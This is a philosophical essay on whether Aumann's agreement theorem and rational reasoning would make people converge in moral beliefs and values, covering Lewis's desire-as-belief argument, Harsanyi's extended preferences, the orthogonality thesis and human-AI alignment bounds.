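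Cowen and Hanson think that Aumann's theorem can apply to morality when people believe that moral questions have correct answers. On their account, the theorem covers any dispute in which people agree on what would be true in each possible world and disagree only about which world is the real one. The dispute can be about how old a car is, whether God created the universe, or whether an act is wrong.

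Suppose Alice and Carol both want whatever is good but disagree about whether the valley matters for its own sake. The table shows how good building the reservoir would be on each view, relative to not building it.

| | Drought | No drought |
|---|---|---|
| Only people's interests matter | 10 | −2 |
| The valley matters for its own sake | −1 | −6 |

If Alice is almost certain of the first view and Carol of the second, their utilities for building are almost the same as before. If they both come to give each view a probability of 1/2, they both value building at 4.5 in a drought and −4 otherwise, so both favour it when the probability of a drought is above 4/8.5, or about 0.47. On this description, their ultimate values were always the same, and seemed to differ only because the original outcomes did not include the moral facts.

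### Moral claims as events

In a Bayesian model, an agent can be uncertain about a claim only if the claim is true in some states and false in others. Many moral claims meet this condition. For example, if Alice and Bob agree that building the reservoir is right exactly when a drought is coming, then the claim that building it is right is true in the states with a coming drought and false in the rest, so the theorem applies as usual.

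Basic moral principles are harder to represent in the model. Philosophers usually hold that such a principle is necessarily true if it is true at all. If two worlds are alike in every other way, flooding the valley cannot be wrong in only one of them. So if the states in the model are all genuinely possible, the principle is true in all of them or false in all of them. Every agent gives it a probability of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, whatever her prior and her evidence. Ideal Bayesian reasoners would then agree about every basic principle, but only because the model cannot represent anyone who is unsure of one, including Alice and Carol.

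Mathematics raises the same problem. The millionth digit of pi could not have been different, yet someone who has never looked it up might sensibly give each possible digit a probability of 1/10. Cowen and Hanson point to a device for such cases called "impossible possible states", citing Jaakko Hintikka (1975) and Daniel Garber (1983). For the digit of pi, the model would have ten states, nine of them impossible. The agent does not know which nine until she does the calculation, and then she rules them out just as she would rule out states after seeing evidence.

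This device lets a model contain both views in the table. Aumann's proof still works because it only adds up probabilities over groups of states and doesn't assume that the states are possible. But while an agreed calculation rules out nine of the ten digits, no agreed procedure rules out either of the two views about the valley.

### A common prior and moral evidence

The theorem also requires a common prior for moral claims. For ordinary claims, shared evidence can partly make up for the lack of one, as it did for Ann and Ben when they watched the same coin. This works only if the evidence is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other. Rainfall, crop prices and the number of farms that fail would presumably be the same whether or not the valley matters for its own sake. For evidence of this kind,

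P(evidence | the valley matters) = P(evidence | it does not),

so conditioning on it leaves the probability of the moral claim where it was. If Alice starts at 0.1 and Carol at 0.9, a lifetime of shared rainfall records will not bring them any closer.

People treat some things as moral evidence, such as a strong feeling that an act is wrong, or the absurd results of a principle in an imagined case. Suppose that Alice and Carol both start with probability 1/2 that the valley really matters. Carol grew up there and tells Alice that she cannot shake the feeling that flooding it would wrong the valley itself. If both think that Carol was three times as likely to have this feeling if the valley really matters, their odds rise from 1 to 3 and both end up at 3/4. But if Alice thinks that anyone who grew up there would have the feeling whether or not the valley really matters, she stays at 1/2 while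 Carol moves to 3/4.

In that case they did not have a common prior, even though both started at 1/2, because a prior also covers combinations of the claim and the evidence. Suppose both think that Carol would have the feeling with probability 0.9 if the valley matters. If it does not matter, Carol puts the probability at 0.3 and Alice at 0.9. The prior probability that the valley does not matter but Carol feels that it does is then 0.15 for Carol and 0.45 for Alice. A common prior for moral claims therefore requires agreement on what counts as evidence for them, and people who disagree about ethics often disagree about this too.

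An exact probability for a moral principle may also seem artificial. Cowen and Hanson note that similar results hold for agents whose beliefs are sets of probability functions. Such agents agree to disagree only when they are mutually aware that their sets do not overlap. If Alice's probability for the claim about the valley ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 and Carol's from 0.5 to 0.9, they need not disagree in this sense. But this definition makes agreement easier to reach by counting fewer differences as disagreement, and Alice and Carol might still vote differently.

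### Reasoners who only approximate Bayesians

Most moral disputes between well-informed people do not seem to depend on private information, but Cowen and Hanson give a reason to listen to others even if those others have no private information. A person's conclusions depend partly on her *mental context*, which includes her style of analysis, her assumptions and what she has been thinking about lately. If she does not know which context is most reliable, she should prefer an average of the estimates from many contexts to her own estimate. Alice should therefore give Carol's opinion some weight even if Carol knows nothing that Alice does not. Alice may reply that growing up in the valley is a bad context for judging its importance. Cowen and Hanson would treat this as another question on which the two should pool what they know.

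One argument for the idea uses Hanson's result about *Bayesian wannabes*, his term for reasoners who can only approximate Bayesian calculations. Wannabes who make a few simple calculations can agree to disagree about a fact only if they would also agree to disagree about something that has the same value in every possible state of the world.

If basic moral principles are necessary truths, their truth is the same in every state, like the value of a digit of pi. Hanson's result implies that wannabes who agreed about things of this kind would also agree about things that vary by state, such as the weather. Because it assumes that first agreement, it gives no reason to expect wannabes to agree about basic principles. For moral disputes we would need the reverse implication, from agreement about things like the weather to agreement about basic principles.

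### From judging something good to wanting it

Suppose Alice and Carol come to agree on the probability of every moral claim. In the table, this made them want the same things because both already wanted whatever was good. An ideal Bayesian reasoner need not want whatever is good. "The valley matters for its own sake" is now an event in the model, like a drought, and any probabilities for events can be combined with any utilities. Alice could be certain that flooding the valley is wrong and still prefer to flood it, and her beliefs and preferences would be coherent. She would simply care about her farm and not about doing wrong.

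Some philosophers would answer that she cannot really believe it is wrong, or that she is irrational if she does. To model this in Bayesian terms, they need a principle that ties the strength of a desire to the probability of a moral claim. The philosopher David Lewis examined the simplest such principle, the *desire-as-belief thesis*, in two papers published in 1988 and 1996. The thesis holds that a rational person desires something exactly to the extent that she believes it would be good. If this were true, two people who agreed on how likely each thing was to be good would also desire each thing to the same degree. Lewis argued that the thesis is inconsistent with decision theory.

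### Lewis's argument

As Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit explain in *Desire Beyond Belief*, Lewis worked with Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which an agent has a probability and a value for every proposition. A proposition is a set of possible worlds. Its value V(A) is the average value of the worlds where it is true, weighted by how likely each of them is given A:

V(A) = Σ C(w | A) × V(w),

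where C is the agent's probability function. If good things have a value of 1 and other things 0, the desire-as-belief thesis says that

V(A) = C(A is good).

Let A be "the valley survives". Helen lives far away and does not know whether the valley has survived or whether its survival would be good. She treats the two questions as independent and gives "yes" a probability of 1/2 on each.

| | Survival is good | Survival is not good |
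|---|---|---|
| The valley survives | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The town floods it | 1/4 | 1/4 |

V(A) is 1/2 under the desire-as-belief thesis. A friend who knows both answers has promised to ring if the town has flooded the valley and its survival would not have been good. The friend doesn't ring, so Helen knows that the valley has survived, or its survival would be good, or both. The three remaining possibilities now have a probability of 1/3 each. Survival is good in two of them, so the probability that it is good is 2/3, and the thesis requires V(A) to rise to 2/3.

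But Helen has ruled out only worlds in which the valley does not survive. The two cells in which it survives are still equally likely, and V(A) is an average over only those two, so it should not have changed.

Suppose Helen then learns that the valley has survived. This leaves only the top row, where the probability that survival is good is 1/2. The thesis now requires V(A) to fall from 2/3 to 1/2. But she has again ruled out only a world in which A is false, and such worlds do not affect V(A).

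In general, if learning A leaves V(A) unchanged, the thesis requires C(A is good | A) to equal C(A is good). Every rational person would have to treat A and "A is good" as independent, whatever evidence she had. Helen treated them as independent at first, but they became dependent when she conditioned on the phone's silence. So a person who satisfies the thesis may stop satisfying it when she conditions on new evidence.

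Treating claims about goodness as necessarily true or necessarily false does not help. Suppose A and B are incompatible and equally likely, and A is necessarily good while B is necessarily not good. The value of "A or B" is then 1/2, the average of 1 and 0. But if "it is good that A or B" is also necessarily true or necessarily false, its probability must be 1 or 0.

### Replies to Lewis

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces the thesis with a principle that he thinks everyone should accept. His *desire-as-expectation thesis* says that the strength of a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness. This is consistent with decision theory. The expected goodness of the valley's survival is an average over the worlds in which it survives, so for Helen it stays at 1/2 after the silence and after she learns that the valley has survived. The probability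 that its survival is good rose to 2/3 only because she ruled out a world where it had not survived.

Alice and Carol followed Broome's principle when they came to value building at 4.5 in a drought. Lewis's argument therefore does not exclude people whose desires follow their beliefs about what is good. But Broome holds that Humeans, who keep beliefs and desires separate, should accept the principle too. A Humean could do so by letting each person's desires determine what counts as good for that person. Alice and Carol would then each desire things in proportion to their expected goodness, but they would still want different things. Agreement about goodness produces the same desires only if goodness is the same for everyone and everyone cares about it in the same way.

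Hájek and Pettit respond differently, by questioning the argument's assumption that "A is good" expresses the same proposition throughout. If goodness depends partly on the agent's state of mind, then "good" is *indexical*, like "here" or "now", and the proposition can change as she learns. They say many people will accept that "rational" works like this, and they explore the same idea for "right" and, on some accounts, "good". For example, a doctor might call a drug "right" on Monday, meaning best given what she knows then. After a test on Tuesday, "right" means best given what she knows on Tuesday. Helen's 2/3 and 1/2 could likewise be probabilities of two different propositions. *Desire Beyond Belief* proposes a variant of desire as belief that uses this idea.

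This makes it easier to connect one person's beliefs to her desires, but harder to connect two people's desires. Alice and Carol could both be certain that "saving the valley is good" and believe different things, just as people in two towns who both say "it is raining here" are making different claims. Sharing all their probabilities would remove this difference if goodness depended only on an agent's probabilities, but not if it also depended on what the agent wants.

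In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) object to an assumption they call Invariance, which they say is inconsistent with the standard formulation of Jeffrey's theory. The conflict concerns what happens to V(A) when someone learns A. The standard formulation assigns zero value to anything certain, since it is no longer news. If A is the proposition that the valley has survived, V(A) should become 0 when Helen learns A, whatever it was before.

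Dropping Invariance undermines Lewis's argument as he gave it but does not save the simple thesis. If V(A) is 0 once Helen is certain of A, and V(A) also equals the probability that A is good, she must be certain that A is not good, so nobody could ever believe that something good had happened. If instead good things count as 1 and bad things as −1, V(A) is 0 only when she thinks A is exactly as likely to be good as bad. Without assuming Invariance, Bradley and Stefánsson refute every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness. Their refutation does not cover versions with more levels.

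Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that Lewis relied on a false assumption, though he says most critics accept the argument and dispute only its importance. Alex Byrne and Hájek proved a stronger version of Lewis's result in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, but also suggest ways to escape it. An opponent of Hume could adopt a form of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about, or could say that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised agents. The second option does not help extend Aumann's theorem, because that theorem is about hyper-idealised agents.

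Even if some of these replies succeed, they show only that a coherent agent's desires can follow her beliefs about what is good, not that they must. The Alice who knows that flooding the valley is wrong and wants it flooded anyway still satisfies Savage's axioms. Any argument that she is irrational has to come from outside decision theory.

### Agreeing about what someone wants

Whether or not there are moral facts, people can agree completely about what Alice wants even if she is the only one who wants it. Recent work on artificial intelligence shows that a lot can depend on this kind of agreement.

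In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi studies how hard it is to get AI systems to act in accordance with human values, treating this as a problem of reaching agreement. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty. For each objective, a function f scores each of D possible states between 0 and 1. The agents announce the scores they expect and update on what they hear. They have agreed when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

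They agree, then, on the expected value of f, and f is the same function for all of them. Suppose f measures how much Alice likes each outcome, on a scale where a reservoir in a drought scores 1, an unneeded reservoir scores 0 and no reservoir scores 1/6. If Alice and an AI system both give a drought a probability of 0.5, they agree that building has an expected score of 0.5. Nayebi adds that the framework also covers agreement about which action is best according to a given utility function. Alice, the system and Carol could therefore all agree that building is best by Alice's utilities, and Carol could still vote against the reservoir.

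Aaronson's bound on the length of a conversation assumes a common prior, and Nayebi drops this assumption. His upper bound on the number of messages is of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term bounds the number of messages the agents need to reach posteriors that a common prior could have produced. According to the proof, as long as the agents disagree, some agent can split a group in her partition after at most about N messages. Each agent can do this at most D − 1 times, so N agents run out of splits after about N²D messages for each objective. The agents then continue with a version of Aaronson's method, which gives the second term. Doubling the number of objectives multiplies that term by 8, and doubling the number of agents multiplies it by 128.

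The first step is doubtful when people have no private information. Suppose Alice's prior for a drought is 0.1, Grace's is 0.4, and neither has any evidence. They can announce these numbers forever without learning anything about the weather, so neither partition splits and the gap remains. The proof relies on the claim that a disagreement always leads to a surprising message. This is true of agents with a common prior, but agents with different priors can fully expect to disagree, as Cowen and Hanson point out. The upper bound therefore seems to need a further assumption, such as that the agents' conversation can always reveal more about the state until their posteriors fit a common prior.

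Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which do not depend on that step. In the worst case, any method of communication takes a number of bits at least proportional to MN² log(1/ε). For a class of methods in which the agents first establish a common prior and no single bit changes the likelihoods very much, this rises to

MN² × [Dν + log(1/ε)],

where ν measures how far apart the priors are. The number of states D can be enormous, because it can grow exponentially with the number of features that a state describes. Nayebi concludes that it is intractable to encode all human values and that people should settle on a small set of objectives.

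The target throughout is what humans want. The first version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), studies when capable AI agents can efficiently "align their actions with human preferences". In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a blog post about the work, Nayebi writes that people often do not care whether AI systems align with each other, "so long as they align to us". In that case, the resources required grow with N instead of N².

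An AI system can therefore learn from the messages what Alice wants, but this does not give it any reason to bring that about. Its designers have to provide that reason separately, by making f the objective on which it acts. A swindler who hopes to sell Alice a useless reservoir also needs to know what she wants, and he could agree with her about the expected score of every outcome. The lower bounds still matter, because a system with a poor estimate of her preferences cannot reliably satisfy them. But a good estimate is not enough, and it would not be enough if f measured moral goodness either, because a human and an AI system could agree on how good every outcome would be and only one of them might act on it.

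## Arguments that fully rational agents would share values

Savage's axioms do not require two people to want the same things, but some economists and philosophers think a fuller account of psychology or reason would. Their arguments do not rely on Aumann's theorem.

### Shared causes and extended preferences

Harsanyi, who held that people with the same information should have the same beliefs, also argued that everyone has the same preferences at a deeper level. He based this on the causes of preferences, such as genes and life experiences. Suppose Alice, who grew up on a farm, wants a reservoir, while Carol wants to save the valley where she grew up. If Carol had had Alice's genes and life, she would presumably want the reservoir too. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, reconstructs the argument and rejects it.

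An ordinary preference is between conditions of life, such as where someone lives and what she owns. An *extended preference* is between combinations of those conditions and personal characteristics, such as living on a farm with a farmer's values or in a city with a banker's. Harsanyi wanted to use extended preferences to compare one person's wellbeing with another's. Many economists thought that only preferences could reveal wellbeing, but Alice's ordinary preferences do not show whether she is better off than Carol. If everyone had the same extended preferences, those could settle the comparison.

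The argument that everyone has the same preferences starts with a complete list, φ, of the causes of a person's preferences. Anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. A single function U(x; φ) therefore gives anybody's utility for x once we know the causes, and psychologists could in principle discover it. Harsanyi seems to have concluded that a universal function must represent universal preferences. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm put the idea more directly. He proposed that we place whatever makes two people's preferences differ "within the object of the preferences", and that the preferences that remain must be identical.

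Broome answers that U gives a separate ranking for each value of φ and does not combine them into one. In his simplest example, a person's preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on her age (t):

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Suppose log c is 3 and log e is 1. Her utility is then 1.5 at age 25 and 2 at age 50. If we divide the formula by t/100, her preferences between comfort and excitement stay the same at every age, but her utility now falls from 6 to 4. So the formula describes how her preferences depend on her age, but not whether she would prefer to be older.

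The same thing happens with upbringing. The numbers in this table are an addition to Broome's argument.

| | A farmer's life, with a reservoir | A life in the unflooded valley |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for someone who grew up on a farm | 10 | 4 |
| Utility for someone who grew up in the valley | 3 | 8 |

Alice and Carol can both accept that the whole table describes people's psychology correctly, but they still rank the two lives in opposite ways. Judging each life from the point of view of someone brought up to it doesn't settle the matter, because the resulting ranking depends on the unit of each row, which is arbitrary. With the current units, the farmer's life scores 10 and life in the valley scores 8. Doubling the second row changes nobody's preferences, but life in the valley then wins by 16 to 10.

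Broome says he would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's. He expects the adviser to prefer the opposite. He knows that he would not value knowledge as he does if he were an adviser, but thinking about what caused his values does not free him from them. He prefers his own life because he values knowledge.

People can share information by describing it, but they cannot share the causes of their values that way. If Carol has seen a forecast that Alice has not, she can tell Alice the forecast, and Alice then has the same evidence. Carol can also tell Alice about her childhood, but hearing about it will not affect Alice the way living through it affected Carol.

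Broome finds a second argument in Harsanyi's work. If Broome had every one of the adviser's characteristics, he would keep nothing of his own personality. The adviser's life would therefore be exactly as good for him as it is for the adviser, and the same goes for anybody else. So if one life is better than another, it is better for everyone, and rational, well-informed people would all prefer it. Broome accepts most of this but doubts that there is always a fact about which life is better. Lives contain different kinds of goods, such as knowledge and luxury, and he thinks no objective scale ranks every amount of one against every amount of the other. The argument works only if a good life consists of a single thing, such as happiness. Greaves and Lederman (2018), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, are more sympathetic to the idea of extended preferences,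 which they think makes sense, but they also conclude that it is not a promising basis for comparing people's wellbeing.

Even if everyone had the same extended preferences, their ultimate values could still differ. Eve and Frank, two farmers who compete for the same water, could agree that it is better to be a farmer with water than one without it. Each would still want the water for their own farm.

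In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes as common to everyone. They explained differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and the ability to enjoy things that people gain from experience. Someone who has listened to a lot of music, for example, enjoys a concert more. Kenneth Arrow, in a passage that Broome quotes, similarly counted both wine and the ability to enjoy it among a person's goods. On this approach, Alice and Carol both want to enjoy their surroundings, and Carol's childhood has made her better at enjoying the valley.

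This may be a good research method, since it makes economists look for an explanation before they say that tastes simply differ. But it may not describe what Carol wants. She might refuse a drug that would make her enjoy a reservoir as much as the valley, because she wants the valley to survive. And if Carol and Alice each want only their own enjoyment, they are in the same position as Eve and Frank.

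### Whether an arbitrary origin discredits a value

Hanson argued that people should not keep different priors if the differences are due to chance. Many of people's values are also due to chance, so his argument might apply to values too.

The priors of his two astronomers were both estimates of the size of the universe, which had no influence on who got which prior. Now suppose a hospital mix-up decided which of two babies, Alice and Carol, grew up on the farm and which in the valley. In a drought, the reservoir is worth 10 to Alice and −1 to Carol, and without the mix-up these values would have been reversed. If these numbers are not estimates of anything, Alice can admit all this and still want the reservoir. She can even judge the life she did not lead by her present values, and be glad that she did not grow up to oppose the reservoir.

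Averaging also makes less sense for values than for priors. Averaging arbitrary priors lowers their expected error, but a utility that does not represent anything has no error to lower. The average of Alice's 10 and Carol's −1 is also undefined until someone decides how to compare their scales.

The origin of a value can still sometimes discredit it. If Carol loves the valley only because she believes her ancestors lived there, and they did not, she has been wanting it as a means or under a false description. If values are beliefs about moral facts, Hanson's argument applies in full, and Alice and Carol should both ask whether their upbringing had any connection with what really matters.

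People can also disown a value because of where it came from. Suppose Carol finds out that a tourist company created her love of the valley by putting a drug in the water. She might want to be rid of it, because she wants her attachments to come from her own experience. But someone else could learn the same thing and not mind. In this case the origin counts against the value only because of another value the person holds, and people may differ in those too.

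In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the argument that liberal values have spread because people are discovering the truth. They object that the same history shaped the people who now judge it, so those people would probably have seen progress wherever it had led. If China had had the industrial revolution, they suggest, modern values might be less individualistic. They compare judging this history to watching a sunset over the sea, where everyone on the beach sees a line of light on the water pointing straight at them, an image they take from Douglas Hofstadter.

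This weakens the inference from "values have been moving towards mine" to "my values are correct". It doesn't give anyone a reason to stop valuing individual freedom, unless the trend was their only reason for valuing it.

### Convergence through full reasoning

The philosopher Michael Smith claimed that fully rational agents would converge in their desires. On his account, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes trying to fit her desires into a systematic whole that she can justify.

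This last requirement goes beyond Savage's axioms. Suppose a woman wants to help drought victims on her own side of a river but not those on the other side, and can point to no difference between them that matters to her. Her preferences may satisfy every axiom, but they do not form a systematic whole. She could fix this by wanting to help both groups or neither. Which change she makes will depend on which of her desires she is less willing to give up. Alice's and Carol's desires may already be systematic, even though one thinks livelihoods matter more than landscapes and the other thinks the reverse. For Smith's claim to be true, reasoning would have to favour one of these systems over the other.

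Derek Parfit similarly thought that people would mostly agree in their moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, had reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. According to Tersman's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), Parfit argued in 1984 that people had pursued moral reasoning without religion for only a short time, so the lack of agreement so far was weak evidence that agreement would never come. Parfit's claim is about beliefs, so it would imply shared desires only if people also came to want what they believed to be good.

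Bernard Williams's account of reasons gives no grounds for expecting rational agents to share values. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from motives she already has. He counted imagination as part of deliberation, so Alice might come to care about the valley by picturing it under water. But she might not, and people who start from different motives can deliberate equally well and reach different conclusions.

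Sharon Street considers an "ideally coherent Caligula", who wants above all to torture people. He has made no mistake about the facts, and his desires fit together perfectly. If his utility for an outcome is the share of humanity that suffers in it, the function is bounded and not constant, so he can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people, though she stresses how unlike any real person he would have to be. Someone who finds this conclusion unacceptable must say that he is overlooking a reason that does not depend on his motives. That requires a different account of reasons from Street's, and an example is not enough to support one.

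Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Monday, although he knows the agony would hurt just as much on Tuesday as on any other day. Many people think this preference is irrational even though it is coherent, and if they are right, rationality requires more than coherence.

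Broome reached a similar conclusion from the idea of coherence. He was arguing against *moderate Humeanism*, which *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defines as the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea seems incoherent. But she might say that having water when she could have had tea is a different outcome from having water when she could have had coffee. Describing her outcomes this finely removes the cycle, and anyone can escape the charge of incoherence in the same way. To prevent this, we seem to need a rule about which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about, and that rule would already limit what people may want. The paper replies that decision theory assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent,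 so the argument does not refute moderate Humeanism.

Even if Parfit and Broome are both right, their arguments rule out only some strange utility functions, those that depend on what day it is or which drinks were on the menu. Alice and Carol do not have such utility functions, so neither argument would make their values more alike.

### Whether ideal reasoners would still disagree

Philosophers who argue about this usually discuss moral beliefs. Tersman calls a moral disagreement *radical* if it would persist in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. Davis's definition of a *deep* disagreement, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, is similar but stricter. The people involved must be aware of all the relevant considerations and make no mistakes in forming their beliefs. They must also know this about each other and be certain that everyone knows it.

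Davis's conditions are close to those of Aumann's theorem, except that he does not require a common prior. This matters because ideal Bayesian reasoners with all the same information could disagree deeply only if they started from different priors for moral claims.

Nobody has observed people in ideal conditions, so the evidence is indirect. Tersman describes a 1954 study in which the philosopher Richard Brandt found differences in basic moral attitudes between the Hopi people and white Americans. Brandt thought that differing factual beliefs could not explain them. Later philosophers have drawn on work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found that certain kinds of violence were more common among white Americans in the South than in the North. They attributed this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many early settlers in the South came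 from herding societies, where a man with a reputation for violent retaliation was less likely to lose his cattle to thieves. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that ignorance of the facts does not explain this difference in attitudes, so it might survive in ideal conditions.

They admit that this is tentative. David Brink, for example, counts a lack of systematic reflection as a shortcoming, and the studies do not show what Southerners and Northerners would think after much more reflection. Some philosophers therefore look at disagreements among moral philosophers, who have reflected more than most people. These disagreements have lasted, which counts against convergence, but philosophers can be biased, and they do not agree about which method of reflection is correct.

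Sampson points out in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* that philosophers agree about many simpler moral claims. Hardly any deny that pain is bad, or think that a crying baby deserves punishment for waking someone up. But they remain divided on questions such as eating meat, capital punishment, and whether killing is morally different from letting die.

Much of this debate is about whether disagreement counts against moral realism, which is a separate question from whether rational people would converge. Enoch (2008) argues in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that disagreement by itself has almost no weight against realism. A realist can say that the many ancient Greeks who thought slavery was permissible were mistaken, without claiming that enough reasoning would have changed their minds. Davis goes further, arguing that moral claims can be true or false,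 and not just relative to a culture, even if people would disagree about some of them in ideal conditions. At least one person in such a disagreement would be wrong, despite having missed no evidence and made no error of logic. So even a successful defence of moral truth would not show that fully rational agents would agree about it.

A principle called *conciliationism* would bring people's moral beliefs together without a common prior. It requires someone who learns that an equally intelligent and well-informed person disagrees with her to move her probability significantly towards that person's. Suppose Alice gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that the valley matters for its own sake, and Carol gives it 0.9. If each moves halfway, they meet at 0.5. Conciliationism adds to Bayesian rationality, because coherence does not require two people with different priors to move at all when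 they learn that they disagree.

Sampson objects that conciliationists should, by their own standard, not be confident of conciliationism, because many able philosophers reject it. David Christensen, a conciliationist, accepts this. Adam Elga, another conciliationist, makes an exception for the principle itself, but Sampson replies that Elga's defence of the exception depends on claims that other able philosophers dispute. The objection means that we cannot confidently use conciliationism to argue that rational people would converge, though it does not show that conciliationism is false.

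### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, or ultimate value. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent agent could therefore have the ultimate aim of making as many paper clips as possible, and would use everything it knew about chemistry, economics and human psychology to do so.

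For ideal Bayesian reasoners, the orthogonality thesis follows almost directly from the fact that any probabilities can be combined with any bounded, non-constant utility function. Better predictions change an agent's probabilities, and better planning gives it more acts to choose from, but neither changes how it ranks complete outcomes. The thesis has exceptions. A very simple mind could not represent a complicated goal, and an agent whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

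Like Stevenson, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, he says that a machine that maximises paper clips and one that maximises pencils "are not disagreeing about anything" but just pursuing different ends. He adds that it would be extreme to take this view of other humans.

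The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. Evolution might give most intelligent species some concern for their young, and people who train an AI system might manage to give it goals like their own. The thesis could be true even if all humans had the same ultimate values.

Some critics object to the definition of intelligence. They argue that an agent lacks an important part of general intelligence if it cannot ask, as people can, whether its own goals are worth pursuing. A defender can reply that the paper-clip maker is able to ask this, but will keep its goal if it judges the goal by how many paper clips keeping it would produce. Reflection would change its mind only if it could discover some truth about value that would then motivate it. A philosopher who believes in such truths can still accept the thesis as Bostrom states it and say that the paper-clip maker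 is intelligent but not fully rational.

Forethought's essay explains why even truths of that kind might not have much effect. *Internalists* about moral judgement hold that anyone who believes that stealing is wrong is to some extent motivated not to steal. If they are right, people may avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their own interests, and the paper-clip maker would have the same reason to do so. *Externalists* deny any necessary connection between moral belief and motivation, so on their view an agent could learn every moral truth and behave as before.

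MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the view that the goodness of an experience is part of what it feels like, so anyone who has it tends to believe it is good. This would give different kinds of agents a common source of evidence about value. They think the view has some merit but advise against being confident in it. The best experiences might also be so alien that most agents could not have them without becoming someone else.

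### How likely convergence is

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They think such convergence is unlikely, even assuming that humanity survives and nothing prevents people from acting on their conclusions, but they don't give it a probability. MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% in the essay is for the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, as a share of the best it could be.

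They accept that people already agree about much, and that many moral disputes come from different beliefs about the facts. But much of the agreement is about means. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want people to be healthy. If technology let each of them build an ideal world, the first might choose uniform bliss in which people had hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

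People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Agreement that comes from pressure might not last if the pressure stopped. It is also unclear whether the world's values are converging. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 study, which they have not checked, that found that values in Western countries and the rest of the world grew further apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce and euthanasia.

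Like Parfit, MacAskill and Moorhouse think people have done very little moral reflection so far, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot must still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of the time they spend reflecting. A hundred times as much reflection would leave them, on average, ten times as far apart.

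The model illustrates their conclusion more than it supports it, because it assumes that nothing pulls people back together. Suppose each round of reflection first moved everyone halfway towards a common view and then added a random step. However long people reflected, their average squared distance from that view would never exceed 4/3 of the average squared length of a step. The disagreement between Parfit and his opponents is about whether reflection involves such a pull.

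Their main argument depends on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view may strike most people as strange, so those who learn it may not want to act on it. In their example, someone choosing a birthday present for her partner may suspect that after countless years of reflection she would see no reason to favour her partner over anyone else, but she will probably still buy the present.

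If there are no objective moral truths, we can at best hope that everyone's own reflection leads them to the same values. Forethought doubts this because ethics has so many "free parameters". Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness. They must still agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it and what kinds of brain would produce them most efficiently. They must also agree on how to reflect, including how to resolve conflicts among their desires and how to weigh intuition against simplicity. Correcting factual errors and inconsistencies does not settle these questions.

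Some readers of the essay replied that they would expect, after reflection, to want other people's wants to be satisfied. This could make people's values converge a great deal. If Alice and Carol each gave equal weight to both of their original sets of wants, on scales they agreed on, they would have the same utility function. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that so much reflection might change a person beyond recognition. They compare her to a six-year-old who is sure that she and her classmate will be best friends forever.

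The free-parameters argument is convincing against exact convergence. How much that matters depends on another of their claims, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If small differences in values led to only a small loss of value, people who agreed only roughly could be content with each other's ideal worlds.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar doubt in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*. Some people fear that a very powerful AI with slightly wrong values would create a world worthless by human standards. Carlsmith argues that if such small differences are so dangerous, we should also worry about powerful humans, unless human values would converge on reflection. In a passage quoted in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, he calls this convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He notes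 that many people mainly want good things for themselves, their families and their communities, and that we cannot assume this would disappear on reflection.

Participants in that discussion disagree about how much this matters. One argues that the problem arises only when someone has enormous power, because in ordinary life people share many concerns, such as keeping oxygen in the atmosphere, and most care about each other for their own sake. Another replies, citing politics, that ordinary people's values diverge in ordinary situations too. Both could be right, since people can share most of their concerns and still fight over the rest.

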